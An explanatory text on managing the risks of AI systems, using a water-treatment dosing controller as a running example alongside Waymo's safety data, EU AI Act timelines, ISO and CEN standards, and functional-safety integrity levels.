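Before the town bought the controller, its operators dosed the water by hand and poisoned some residents once a century on average. With the controller, a poisoning happens once in 500 years, or 0.002 times a year. A better alarm would cost €800 a year and catch a quarter of the overdoses that now get through. A second storage tank would cost €80,000 a year and catch nearly all the rest. Officials value preventing one burn at €20,000, and the national limit for a poisoning is once in 1,000 years.

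The better alarm would reduce the rate to 0.0015 a year, which is still above the limit of 0.001. It would prevent 0.0005 × 50 = 0.025 burns a year, worth €500. The alarm costs €800, which is more than €500 but hardly grossly disproportionate to it, so ALARP requires the alarm. The tank would prevent at most 0.0015 × 50 = 0.075 burns a year, worth €1,500. It costs more than fifty times that, so ALARP does not require it.

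| Test | Is the controller acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No, even with the better alarm |
| ALARP | Yes, once the supplier adds the better alarm |
| Comparison with hand dosing | Yes, as it is |
| Article 9 | It depends on the supplier's criteria and on what counts as feasible |

The fixed limit could increase poisonings here, because if the town can't afford the tank and goes back to hand dosing, it will have five times as many as it has now. The comparison is too lenient, because it lets the supplier leave out an €800 alarm on the grounds that people used to do worse. A strict reader of Article 9 could argue that the tank is compulsory because it is technically feasible. The supplier could reply that the tank is part of the plant, not the design of the AI system.

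### How much evidence a low risk needs

All four answers assume that the estimate of 0.002 is right. When a harm is rare, this is hard to show by watching the system run.

Say that failures happen independently, at a steady rate of r per unit of exposure. A unit could be a mile, an hour or a year. If we cut n units into a great many small pieces, each piece passes without failure with a probability just under 1. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the chance of no failures at all, which is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the record must be long enough that a system failing at rate r would get through it cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

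e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

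The requirement of 275 million miles is based on the 2016 death rate and changes as the rate does. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which means a requirement of between 214 and 272 million miles. One death along the way raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, where r is the death rate per mile, or to 435 million miles at the 2016 rate. A good fleet can also fail by bad luck, since cars ten times safer than human drivers would still have about a one in four chance of killing somebody within 275 million miles.

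Estimating a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 expected deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%.

The water plant has the same problem. Showing that it poisons people less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a poisoning, or ten years at 300 identical plants. Engineers usually avoid this by testing the parts separately. To show that the alarm misses fewer than one overdose in fifty, they need only about 150 simulated overdoses with no misses. They can then multiply the parts' failure rates, as long as the parts fail independently and don't, for example, share a sensor.

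### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Waymo compares its crashes with police records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Because people don't report every crash, it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that adjustment, the reduction it reports in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

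Outside researchers have reached similar results with less data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Companies must report driverless-car bumps that most people would ignore, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They put 22% of the crashes in that group, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

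| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Compared with | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways |
| Crashes worth reporting to the police | Not among the headline results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate comparison |
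| Deaths | No separate figure | None, against about one expected |

The agreement on injuries is good evidence, since the two studies corrected for unreported crashes in different ways. But they aren't fully independent, because the institute had to use Waymo's own mileage. American law doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's rivals release little or none. Also, nearly half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82% too, and an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car.

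No one has yet proved that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, average drivers would have 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, and their chance of matching Waymo's record of none would be e^(−1.1), or about 33%.

Waymo's larger data set doesn't establish whether its cars reduce deaths either. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction means roughly 3 crashes involving death or serious injury where human drivers would have had 58. The figure would be the same whether all three crashes had killed someone or none had. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when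 it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes fewer deaths likely, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Waymo's figures also combine the miles from all its software releases, so years of good driving could mask a bad update for a while. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence about driving in it.

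### Banned without a crash

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company corrects the problems.

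The department based the ban on exposure to danger. A comparison of injuries could not have justified it, because there were no injuries to count. In Guide 51's terms, cars driving among road workers are a hazardous situation, and Waymo's cars had kept driving among them after the company's earlier corrections. Waiting for a statistically significant number of worker deaths would have taken far too long. The ban is also compatible with Waymo's good record on city streets, which are a different setting.

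### Who sets the limit?

Before each software release, Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough", using its own safety case and acceptance criteria. California could overrule that decision. Waymo says that its crash data are not meant to show whether the cars are safe enough.

The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* would give providers of high-risk AI systems a similar role. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. A criterion such as "no more than one poisoning in 1,000 years" is objective in the sense that anyone can check whether the system meets it, but choosing 1,000 years over 500 is still a value judgement.

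There are good reasons for leaving the levels open. The standard has to cover both systems that mark exams and systems that dose drinking water, and no single number would make sense for both. As knowledge changes, a limit written into the standard could also become outdated before a committee revised it. Providers also know their own systems best. Makers of medical devices have long set their own criteria under ISO 14971, and the draft closely follows the wording of ISO 14971 on this point.

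The main objection is that whoever profits from a system decides how dangerous it may be. At the water plant, the supplier would pay for the better alarm, but the residents would suffer the burns. Uber made such a choice when it delayed its test car's braking to avoid false alarms, and the woman crossing the road in Tempe had no say in it. Competition can make this worse, because a supplier with a strict limit may lose sales to one with a lax limit.

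The comparison with medical devices is weak because the two are checked differently. In the EU, an independent body reviews the riskier devices before sale, but under the AI Act the providers of most high-risk systems, including those used in water supply, check their own compliance. The same company can therefore set the risk limit, estimate the risk and declare it acceptable.

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to prove that they meet the definition. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, mostly govern themselves through voluntary commitments, such as capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Behrens and Özcan accept that no other industry resembles advanced AI in every important way, and they point out that official limits often arrive late. The United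 States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

The draft standard gives people exposed to a risk some influence through consultation, which it defines as seeking views before making a decision. It notes that consultation is useful when a provider sets its criteria. Charities, lawyers or independent experts can speak for people who are hard to reach. But consultation is much weaker than a vote, because a provider can hear these people's views and still keep its limit unchanged.

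Flexibility is easier to justify in a general standard than in rules for a particular use. A single risk limit for all AI would be foolish, but a water regulator could reasonably cap the rate of poisonings at every plant and let each supplier choose how to stay under the cap. Where no regulator does this, providers could at least publish their criteria for acceptable risk. Residents could then object if, for example, their supplier had accepted one poisoning in 500 years.

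### Why rights are harder to trade

ALARP and comparisons with human performance both add up gains and losses across a population. This is reasonable for injuries such as burns, where fewer is better and it matters little who avoids them, but it works badly for rights, because each person holds their own. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her religion, it doesn't help her that the program treats a thousand others more fairly than the old manager did.

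The draft standard calls a right, such as privacy, "qualified" if the law permits interference with it under certain conditions. Under the EU Charter, any limit on such a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Proportionality involves some weighing, so rights do not rule out trade-offs altogether. But the other conditions must be met first, and a provider can't make up for failing them with benefits elsewhere. If the water plant's controller secretly records its operators' private conversations to check that they are awake, the supplier can't defend this just by showing that it prevents 0.025 burns a year.

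Rights also lack a common scale of severity. An interference with a right may cause no loss, so there may be no injury to measure or price. Courts ultimately decide whether an interference was lawful, and a judge may disagree with a provider that scored it as "low risk".

### When the average hides a group

Even for ordinary injuries, a good average can hide people who are worse off. Imagine that hand dosing gave each of a town's 10,000 residents a 10 in 100,000 chance of a burn every year. The new controller cuts this to 2 in 100,000 for 9,500 of them. The other 500 live next to the plant, where an overdose arrives before the alarm can stop it, and their risk rises to 30 in 100,000. The new average is

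(9,500 × 2 + 500 × 30) ÷ 10,000 = 3.4 in 100,000.

The supplier can truthfully say that the average risk has fallen by two thirds, although the risk to the 500 people nearest the plant has tripled. A limit on each person's risk or a separate comparison for each district would reveal this increase.

Comparing each group separately takes much more data. By the rule of three, a group that accounts for 5% of the exposure needs twenty times as much total exposure before a clean record proves the same limit for it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times theirs. That figure came from only three crashes, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 3.69, so the cars might have been much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. With over five times the mileage, Waymo now reports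 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists.

The risk to children is harder to assess. The draft standard treats everyone under 18 as part of a vulnerable group, and Article 9 requires providers to consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into a Waymo that had hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but its published comparison doesn't separate children from adults.

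## How risk-management standards work across the life cycle

After deciding how much risk it will accept, a supplier still has to find the dangers in its product, estimate the risks they pose and reduce those risks below that level. Risk-management standards, which differ most in whose losses they include, set out the order of this work from the first idea for a system to its retirement.

### Risk to whom?

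ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the guide, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, describes it as guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, for use alongside ISO 31000. The summary lists eleven kinds of objective that an organisation should take into account. Safety is one of them, along with fairness, maintainability and AI expertise.

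Product-safety standards cover harm to the people a product might injure. Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as Guide 51 does. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* takes the same approach, with its own definition of harm. Its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", but it has an annex on ISO 31000 for readers familiar with that organizational approach.

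The two approaches can rank the same events very differently. Suppose the supplier of the water plant's controller ranks its own risks by expected yearly cost. A competitor has hinted at a patent suit, and the supplier puts the chance at one in ten a year and the cost at €2 million, for an expected cost of €200,000 a year. A poisoning has a probability of 0.002 a year and would burn fifty people. The supplier's lawyers expect to settle for €20,000 each, or €1 million in all, so the expected cost of the poisoning is €2,000 a year, a hundredth of that of the lawsuit. If an insurer would pay the settlement, the supplier may leave the poisoning off its list altogether. Under ISO 14971 or the European draft, the patent suit would not be on the list, because it injures nobody.

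ISO 31000 doesn't require anyone to rank risks this way. A supplier can make public safety an objective in its own right and refuse to trade it for money, and a sensible one would also count the sales it would lose after a poisoning. But under the guide, the supplier makes that choice without the townspeople.

The organisational approach catches some dangers that product analysis can miss. If a patent suit bankrupts a supplier, nobody will update its controller or answer the operator's calls at night. A careful supplier therefore keeps one list of organisational risks and another of product hazards, and doesn't ignore a hazard because it ranks low on the organisational list.

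### Management systems and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI *management systems*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It requires the organisation to assess its risks and consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard. Because the certificate covers the organisation, it is weak evidence that any particular controller doses water correctly.

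NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policy, responsibility and organisational culture, and continues throughout the other three. *Map* establishes where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong there. *Measure* covers testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* covers deciding which to deal with first and dealing with them. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems.

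| | Whose losses count | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's | Any decision under uncertainty; for 23894, those involving AI | Guidance |
| ISO 14971 | People's, including damage to property and the environment | A medical device | Requirements |
| *AI Risk Management* | People's, including interference with their rights | An AI system | Draft requirements |
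| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's, and those of people its systems affect | An organisation's AI work as a whole | Requirements, with certification |
| NIST framework | People's, organisations' and ecosystems' | Any AI system | Voluntary guidance |

### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The steps in *AI Risk Management* are easiest to follow on one product. Suppose the supplier is developing a new model of the controller that sets the dose of caustic soda once an hour instead of every minute. Before any analysis, the supplier needs competent staff, a plan, a *risk management file* for its records, and criteria for acceptable risk. It decides to accept no more than one poisoning in 1,000 years at each plant, or 0.001 a year.

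The analysis starts from the intended purpose, which here is to keep the treated water within a stated range of acidity at plants with a storage tank, an alarm and an operator on shift. The draft defines the purpose by everything the provider has published about the system, including its advertising. If a sales brochure promises that the controller needs no operator, the provider has widened the purpose and must analyse the controller's use at an unstaffed plant.

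Reasonably foreseeable misuse comes next. Under the draft, it can also result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An operator might switch off an alarm that sounds too often. A town might connect the plant to an AI program that buys electricity when it is cheap and starts the water pumps at odd hours, so the flow changes faster than an hourly dose can follow. Neither the controller nor the electricity program would be faulty, and a supplier that studied only its own product would probably miss the problem.

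The supplier then identifies the features of the system that affect risk, such as river conditions missing from its training data. It uses these to work out hazards, hazardous situations and the scenarios that could lead to harm, such as a sensor drifting overnight.

### Estimation and evaluation

At one decision an hour, the controller makes 8,760 decisions a year. Early trials suggest that one in 10,000 would order a dangerous dose. The tank, the alarm and the operator would together let one in fifty of these reach people's taps. The estimated rate of poisonings is

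8,760 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 ≈ 0.0175 a year,

or one in about 57 years. The supplier must also judge how severe a poisoning would be, but the draft doesn't require a numerical measure of severity. It would be enough to class burns to the mouth and throat as serious, without putting a price on them.

Evaluation means comparing the estimate with the criterion. A rate of 0.0175 is more than seventeen times the supplier's limit of 0.001, so the supplier has to reduce it. A rival with the same controller and the same estimate would not have to reduce the rate if it accepted one poisoning in fifty years.

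### Testing the estimate

ISO 14971 has no separate step for testing, but the draft European standard places one between risk evaluation and risk control. Article 9 of the AI Act, which the draft supports, requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they defined in advance. This stops a supplier from running the tests first and then choosing a threshold that the controller meets.

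By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 decisions with no dangerous ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous. At one decision an hour, a plant would need almost three and a half years to produce that many. The supplier can replay old river data through the controller in an afternoon, but this won't test how the controller handles a drought if the data doesn't include one.

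The draft therefore also covers testing in real-world conditions. According to the draft, such tests can require participants' informed consent. This is harder for a water company to get than for a hospital, because the company can't easily ask everyone who might drink from a tap. One way to avoid this problem is to let the new controller calculate doses for several months while the old one runs the pump, and to compare the two sets of doses. Nobody drinks water treated by the new controller, but the company doesn't find out how that controller responds to the effects of its own doses.

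### Which controls come first

Article 9 and ISO 14971 rank controls in the same order. The provider should first remove or reduce the danger through design, then add protective measures for what remains, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. The order favors controls that depend less on people. A warning in the manual, for example, helps only if the operator has read it and remembers it when it is needed.

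Risk management by a provider tends to start after someone has decided to buy the product. For some plants that treat acidic water, the best design might be a bed of crushed limestone, which neutralises the water as it dissolves. Limestone dissolves very slowly once the water is no longer acidic, so it can't make the water alkaline enough to burn someone. But a plant with limestone may not need an AI controller, and a company that sells controllers is unlikely to recommend limestone.

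With caustic soda, the supplier could specify a smaller pump. Yet the pump has to cope with spring floods, when the plant treats several times as much water as usual, and a pump that large can still overdose the town on a dry August night. So the supplier adds a protective measure: a limiter between the controller and the pump. This simple device calculates the highest safe dose from the flow and acidity of the incoming water, and blocks anything higher. It fails to block one dangerous dose in 100. If its failures have nothing to do with the controller's, the rate of poisonings becomes

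0.0175 × 0.01 = 0.000175 a year,

or one in about 5,700 years, which is well within the limit.

Now suppose that the limiter reads the same acidity sensor as the controller, and that false readings from this sensor cause 5% of the controller's dangerous decisions. When the sensor reports very acidic water, the limiter also calculates that a large dose is safe, and lets all of these decisions through. It still stops 99 in 100 of the rest. The rate is then

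0.0175 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0175 × 0.0595 ≈ 0.00104 a year.

This is six times the previous figure and just over the supplier's limit. The sensor causes only one in twenty dangerous decisions, but it now accounts for 84% of the poisonings because the limiter stops most of the dangerous decisions that have other causes.

A limiter ten times as reliable would reduce the rate by only 14%, to about 0.00089, because it would still act on the false readings. Giving the existing limiter a separate sensor would bring the rate back to 0.000175, as long as the two sensors fail independently. Either change would meet the supplier's criterion, and a supplier interested only in meeting it might pick the cheaper one. But Article 9 requires reducing risk through design as far as technically feasible, which is a good reason to choose the second sensor.

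The draft requires the supplier to verify that its controls are in place and work. The supplier could test the limiter by sending it 300 dangerous doses. If the limiter blocks them all, the test shows that it fails less than one time in 100. But if the sensor is working properly during the test, the limiter will pass and the shared weakness will go unnoticed. The testers would have to falsify the sensor reading to find it. Under the draft's definition, verification can also consist of reviewing documents, and here an engineer with the wiring diagram could find the problem in minutes.

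### Residual risk and review

With the second sensor fitted, the supplier evaluates the residual risk and checks that it has dealt with every hazard on its list. It must also look for dangers the controls have introduced. For example, the limiter might block a large dose when the river really is very acidic, and the untreated water would then dissolve lead from the old pipes.

Suppose this would cause 0.0009 harmful episodes a year. That figure and the 0.000175 for burns are each under the limit of 0.001, but they add up to 0.001075, which is over it. Under the draft, the overall residual risk has its own criteria and its own evaluation. Without that step, a supplier could make almost any product acceptable by dividing its risks into small enough pieces. Addition gives only a rough answer because lead poisoning and a burned mouth are different harms, so someone still has to judge whether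 the overall risk is acceptable.

A final review comes before release. Under ISO 14971, reviewers check that the company has carried out its plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that the company has a way to collect information once customers use the product. The draft has the same step and describes the process as continuous and iterative, so the supplier returns to earlier steps whenever it learns something that changes the analysis.

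### From conception to retirement

The draft takes its definition of the life cycle from systems engineering and includes installation, maintenance, repair, modification and decommissioning. Each stage provides something that is hard to get at another.

| Stage | What it contributes | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The purpose, and the chance to choose a safer approach | Deciding between caustic soda and limestone |
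| Design and training | Changes to the system while they are cheap | Adding drought years to the training data; giving the limiter its own sensor |
| Testing | Evidence for the estimates | Replaying 30,000 decisions; falsifying a sensor reading |
| Installation | A check of the assumptions at the actual site | Finding that a town has no storage tank |
| Use and maintenance | Failure rates in real conditions | Counting the doses that the limiter blocks |
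| Modification | A reason to reopen the analysis | Fitting a larger pump or retraining the controller |
| Retirement | A safe handover to whatever comes next | Retraining operators to dose by hand; closing the remote link |

The supplier can learn how often the controller actually goes wrong only during the use stage. If the one-in-10,000 estimate is right, each plant's controller orders a dangerous dose 0.876 times a year, and the limiter blocks nearly all of them. A supplier with 100 plants should see more than 80 blocked doses a year, enough to check the estimate long before anyone is poisoned.

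Using a controller that keeps learning after release, which the draft calls *continuous learning*, also modifies it. After a month, it is no longer the same controller the supplier tested. The supplier can repeat the tests before each update takes effect, or switch off learning after release and accept that the controller won't adapt to changes in the river.

Retiring a system can also cause harm, which is easy to overlook because the product seems to be out of use. After ten years with an automatic controller, the operators may never have set a dose themselves, so switching it off could put the town at more risk than leaving it on.

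### The legal timetable

European providers don't yet have to do most of this by law. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including risk management, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and water supply. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was due to late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

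The regulation also changes which systems count as high-risk. In water supply, the Act covers AI used as a "safety component". The new definition covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. The supplier's controller probably counts as a safety component, because its failure would endanger the town and that part of the definition doesn't mention purpose. But the preamble leaves the supplier some room to argue that the controller only automates dosing.

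Products already on sale get a further exemption. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Suppose the supplier sells its first hourly controller in November 2027 and discovers the shared sensor a year later. If adding a second sensor counts as a significant change, the supplier would have to meet all the new duties once it fixed the problem, so it has a reason to leave the design alone. Liability for a poisoning gives it a reason to fix it, though perhaps a weaker one if it is insured. The Act as adopted in 2024 also sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which would limit the exemption if the town runs its own plant.

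The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the European Commission published its decision on the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes clauses on design, data, suppliers, system changes and serious-incident reporting, and an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its work, but the certificate doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance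 that EN 18286 does.

*AI Risk Management* is still a draft. Germany's standards body lists a public comment period that ended on 11 November 2026, and publication is expected on 30 March 2027. A supplier can therefore already gain a presumption that its quality management complies with Article 17, but not that its risk analysis complies with Article 9. It will have to demonstrate compliance with Article 9 itself unless the Commission cites the finished standard before the deadline.

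### Do process standards certify paperwork?

A product can be dangerous even when an auditor finds that its maker has every procedure a standard requires. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone regulators had not approved for the purpose. The auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never had the implants inspected. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to examine devices or visit unannounced, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. This case was extreme because the company was committing fraud, but an honest company with a bad design could pass the same kind of audit.

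EN 18286 is open to this objection. Its October 2025 draft explains quality as compliance with all the requirements the AI Act places on providers. A quality system that is good in this sense makes it more likely that staff test the controller and keep the results, but it doesn't limit how often the controller may be wrong.

The objection is weaker against *AI Risk Management*, which requires the supplier to commit to figures or other objective criteria. If the supplier's file gives a rate of 0.000175 and the wiring diagram shows one shared sensor, an outsider who reads both can prove the estimate wrong. But it is hard to get an outsider to read them, because most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, and an authority may see the file only after something has gone wrong.

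The alternative is to prescribe the product's features. A rule that every dosing controller must have a limiter would be clear and easy to check, but the plant with the shared sensor would meet it and still have six times the expected risk. A process that makes engineers look for ways to defeat the limiter is more likely to find the fault. The draft also requires providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice, so legal requirements can become stricter without a new standard.

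For dangers that engineers already understand, a fixed rule is cheaper to enforce and harder to evade than a process rule. A water regulator, for example, could forbid any limiter from sharing a sensor with the controller it limits. Process rules are most useful for dangers that no fixed rule covers yet, and they work only if the people doing the analysis are competent and willing to report bad news to their employer.

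### Who writes the standards?

European product law has left technical details to standards since 1985. The EU's legislators set the essential requirements, and private standards bodies work out how to meet them. Critics object that AI standards now shape decisions about people's rights, which legislators usually debate in public. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such decisions.

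Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to Euronews (2025). These shares don't translate directly into votes, because the committee's experts write the drafts but national standards bodies vote on them. Companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems fail, but a supplier's employees may see some costs more clearly than a resident would.

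Outsiders find it hard to check what influence anyone has had. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential. In May 2025 the Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which is responsible for *AI Risk Management*. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In Germany, access to the full draft costs at least €173.40.

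The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called that quotation incomplete and accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards.

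The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and suggested how. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicized this request.

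The Ombudsman could judge only the Commission, so the decision to clear it doesn't establish that the standards bodies are open enough. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends their record, citing the widest participation ever in European AI standards, a special task group on inclusiveness and a public enquiry on every draft. But the same statement, from October 2025, also announced exceptional measures to save time. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and if the response to a public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. A charity that found a mistake in *AI Risk Management* this autumn may therefore have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

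Secrecy does the least damage when the question is technical. Engineers can work out in private whether a limiter needs its own sensor, and anyone can test their answer later. But people outside the committee have as good a claim to be heard as its members on questions such as whether a town may record its operators to keep them awake, or how residents' views should count when a supplier sets its limit. The committee could publish its minutes and name the experts' employers with little effort, and the standards would remain flexible.

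Legislators will have an opportunity to require this. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, and the European Parliament and the member states must approve it.

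## Machine learning inside safety functions

The limiter at the water plant exists only to prevent harm. Engineers call such a device a *safety function* because it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on these functions working when needed. The limiter performs a short calculation, and engineers know how to show that such a calculation is correct. Other dangers are harder to recognise than an oversized dose, and a company may want to use a learned model to detect some of them.

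### Integrity levels

The main standard for safety functions is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Engineers first work out how far a function has to reduce a risk, which determines its *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Each level has a band of permitted failure rates. For functions needed no more than once a year, the band limits how often they fail when called on, and for functions in frequent or constant use, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

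| Level | Rare use: failures when called on | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

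The water plant's limiter had to cut poisonings by a factor of about 17, which puts it in SIL 1. The two columns are easy to mix up. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* mistakenly labels the figures for rare use "per hour", which would allow a SIL 3 function to fail dangerously almost nine times a year.

IEC 61508 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* happens when a part wears out or breaks, for example when a relay's contacts stick together. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can measure how often it happens across thousands of relays and add a spare. A *systematic failure* has a cause in the design, the manufacturing or the operating instructions, and only a change to one of these removes it. If a program confuses litres with gallons, every copy makes the same mistake on the same input, so adding a spare copy doesn't help.

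Engineers can calculate a rate for random failures and compare it with the table. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer mistakes. Its part on software recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Why a learned model fits badly

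In an invented example, a robot arm sorts metal castings in a fenced cell, and a learned model plans its movements from camera images. About once every two years, somebody walks in while the arm is moving. If a laser scanner monitoring the floor detects anything close to the arm, a simple safety controller stops it. The scanner can't tell a worker from the cart that brings new castings, so the arm also stops for every cart. The owner would like to replace the scanner with a camera and a model that recognises people.

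ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, covers proposals like this one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report's explanation of why learned models are hard to verify starts with their lack of a specification. An engineer can write down which doses the limiter must block and trace that rule to a line of code, but nobody can write down what a person looks like from every angle in every light. Training images replace the specification, and they contain no separate statements for an engineer to check.

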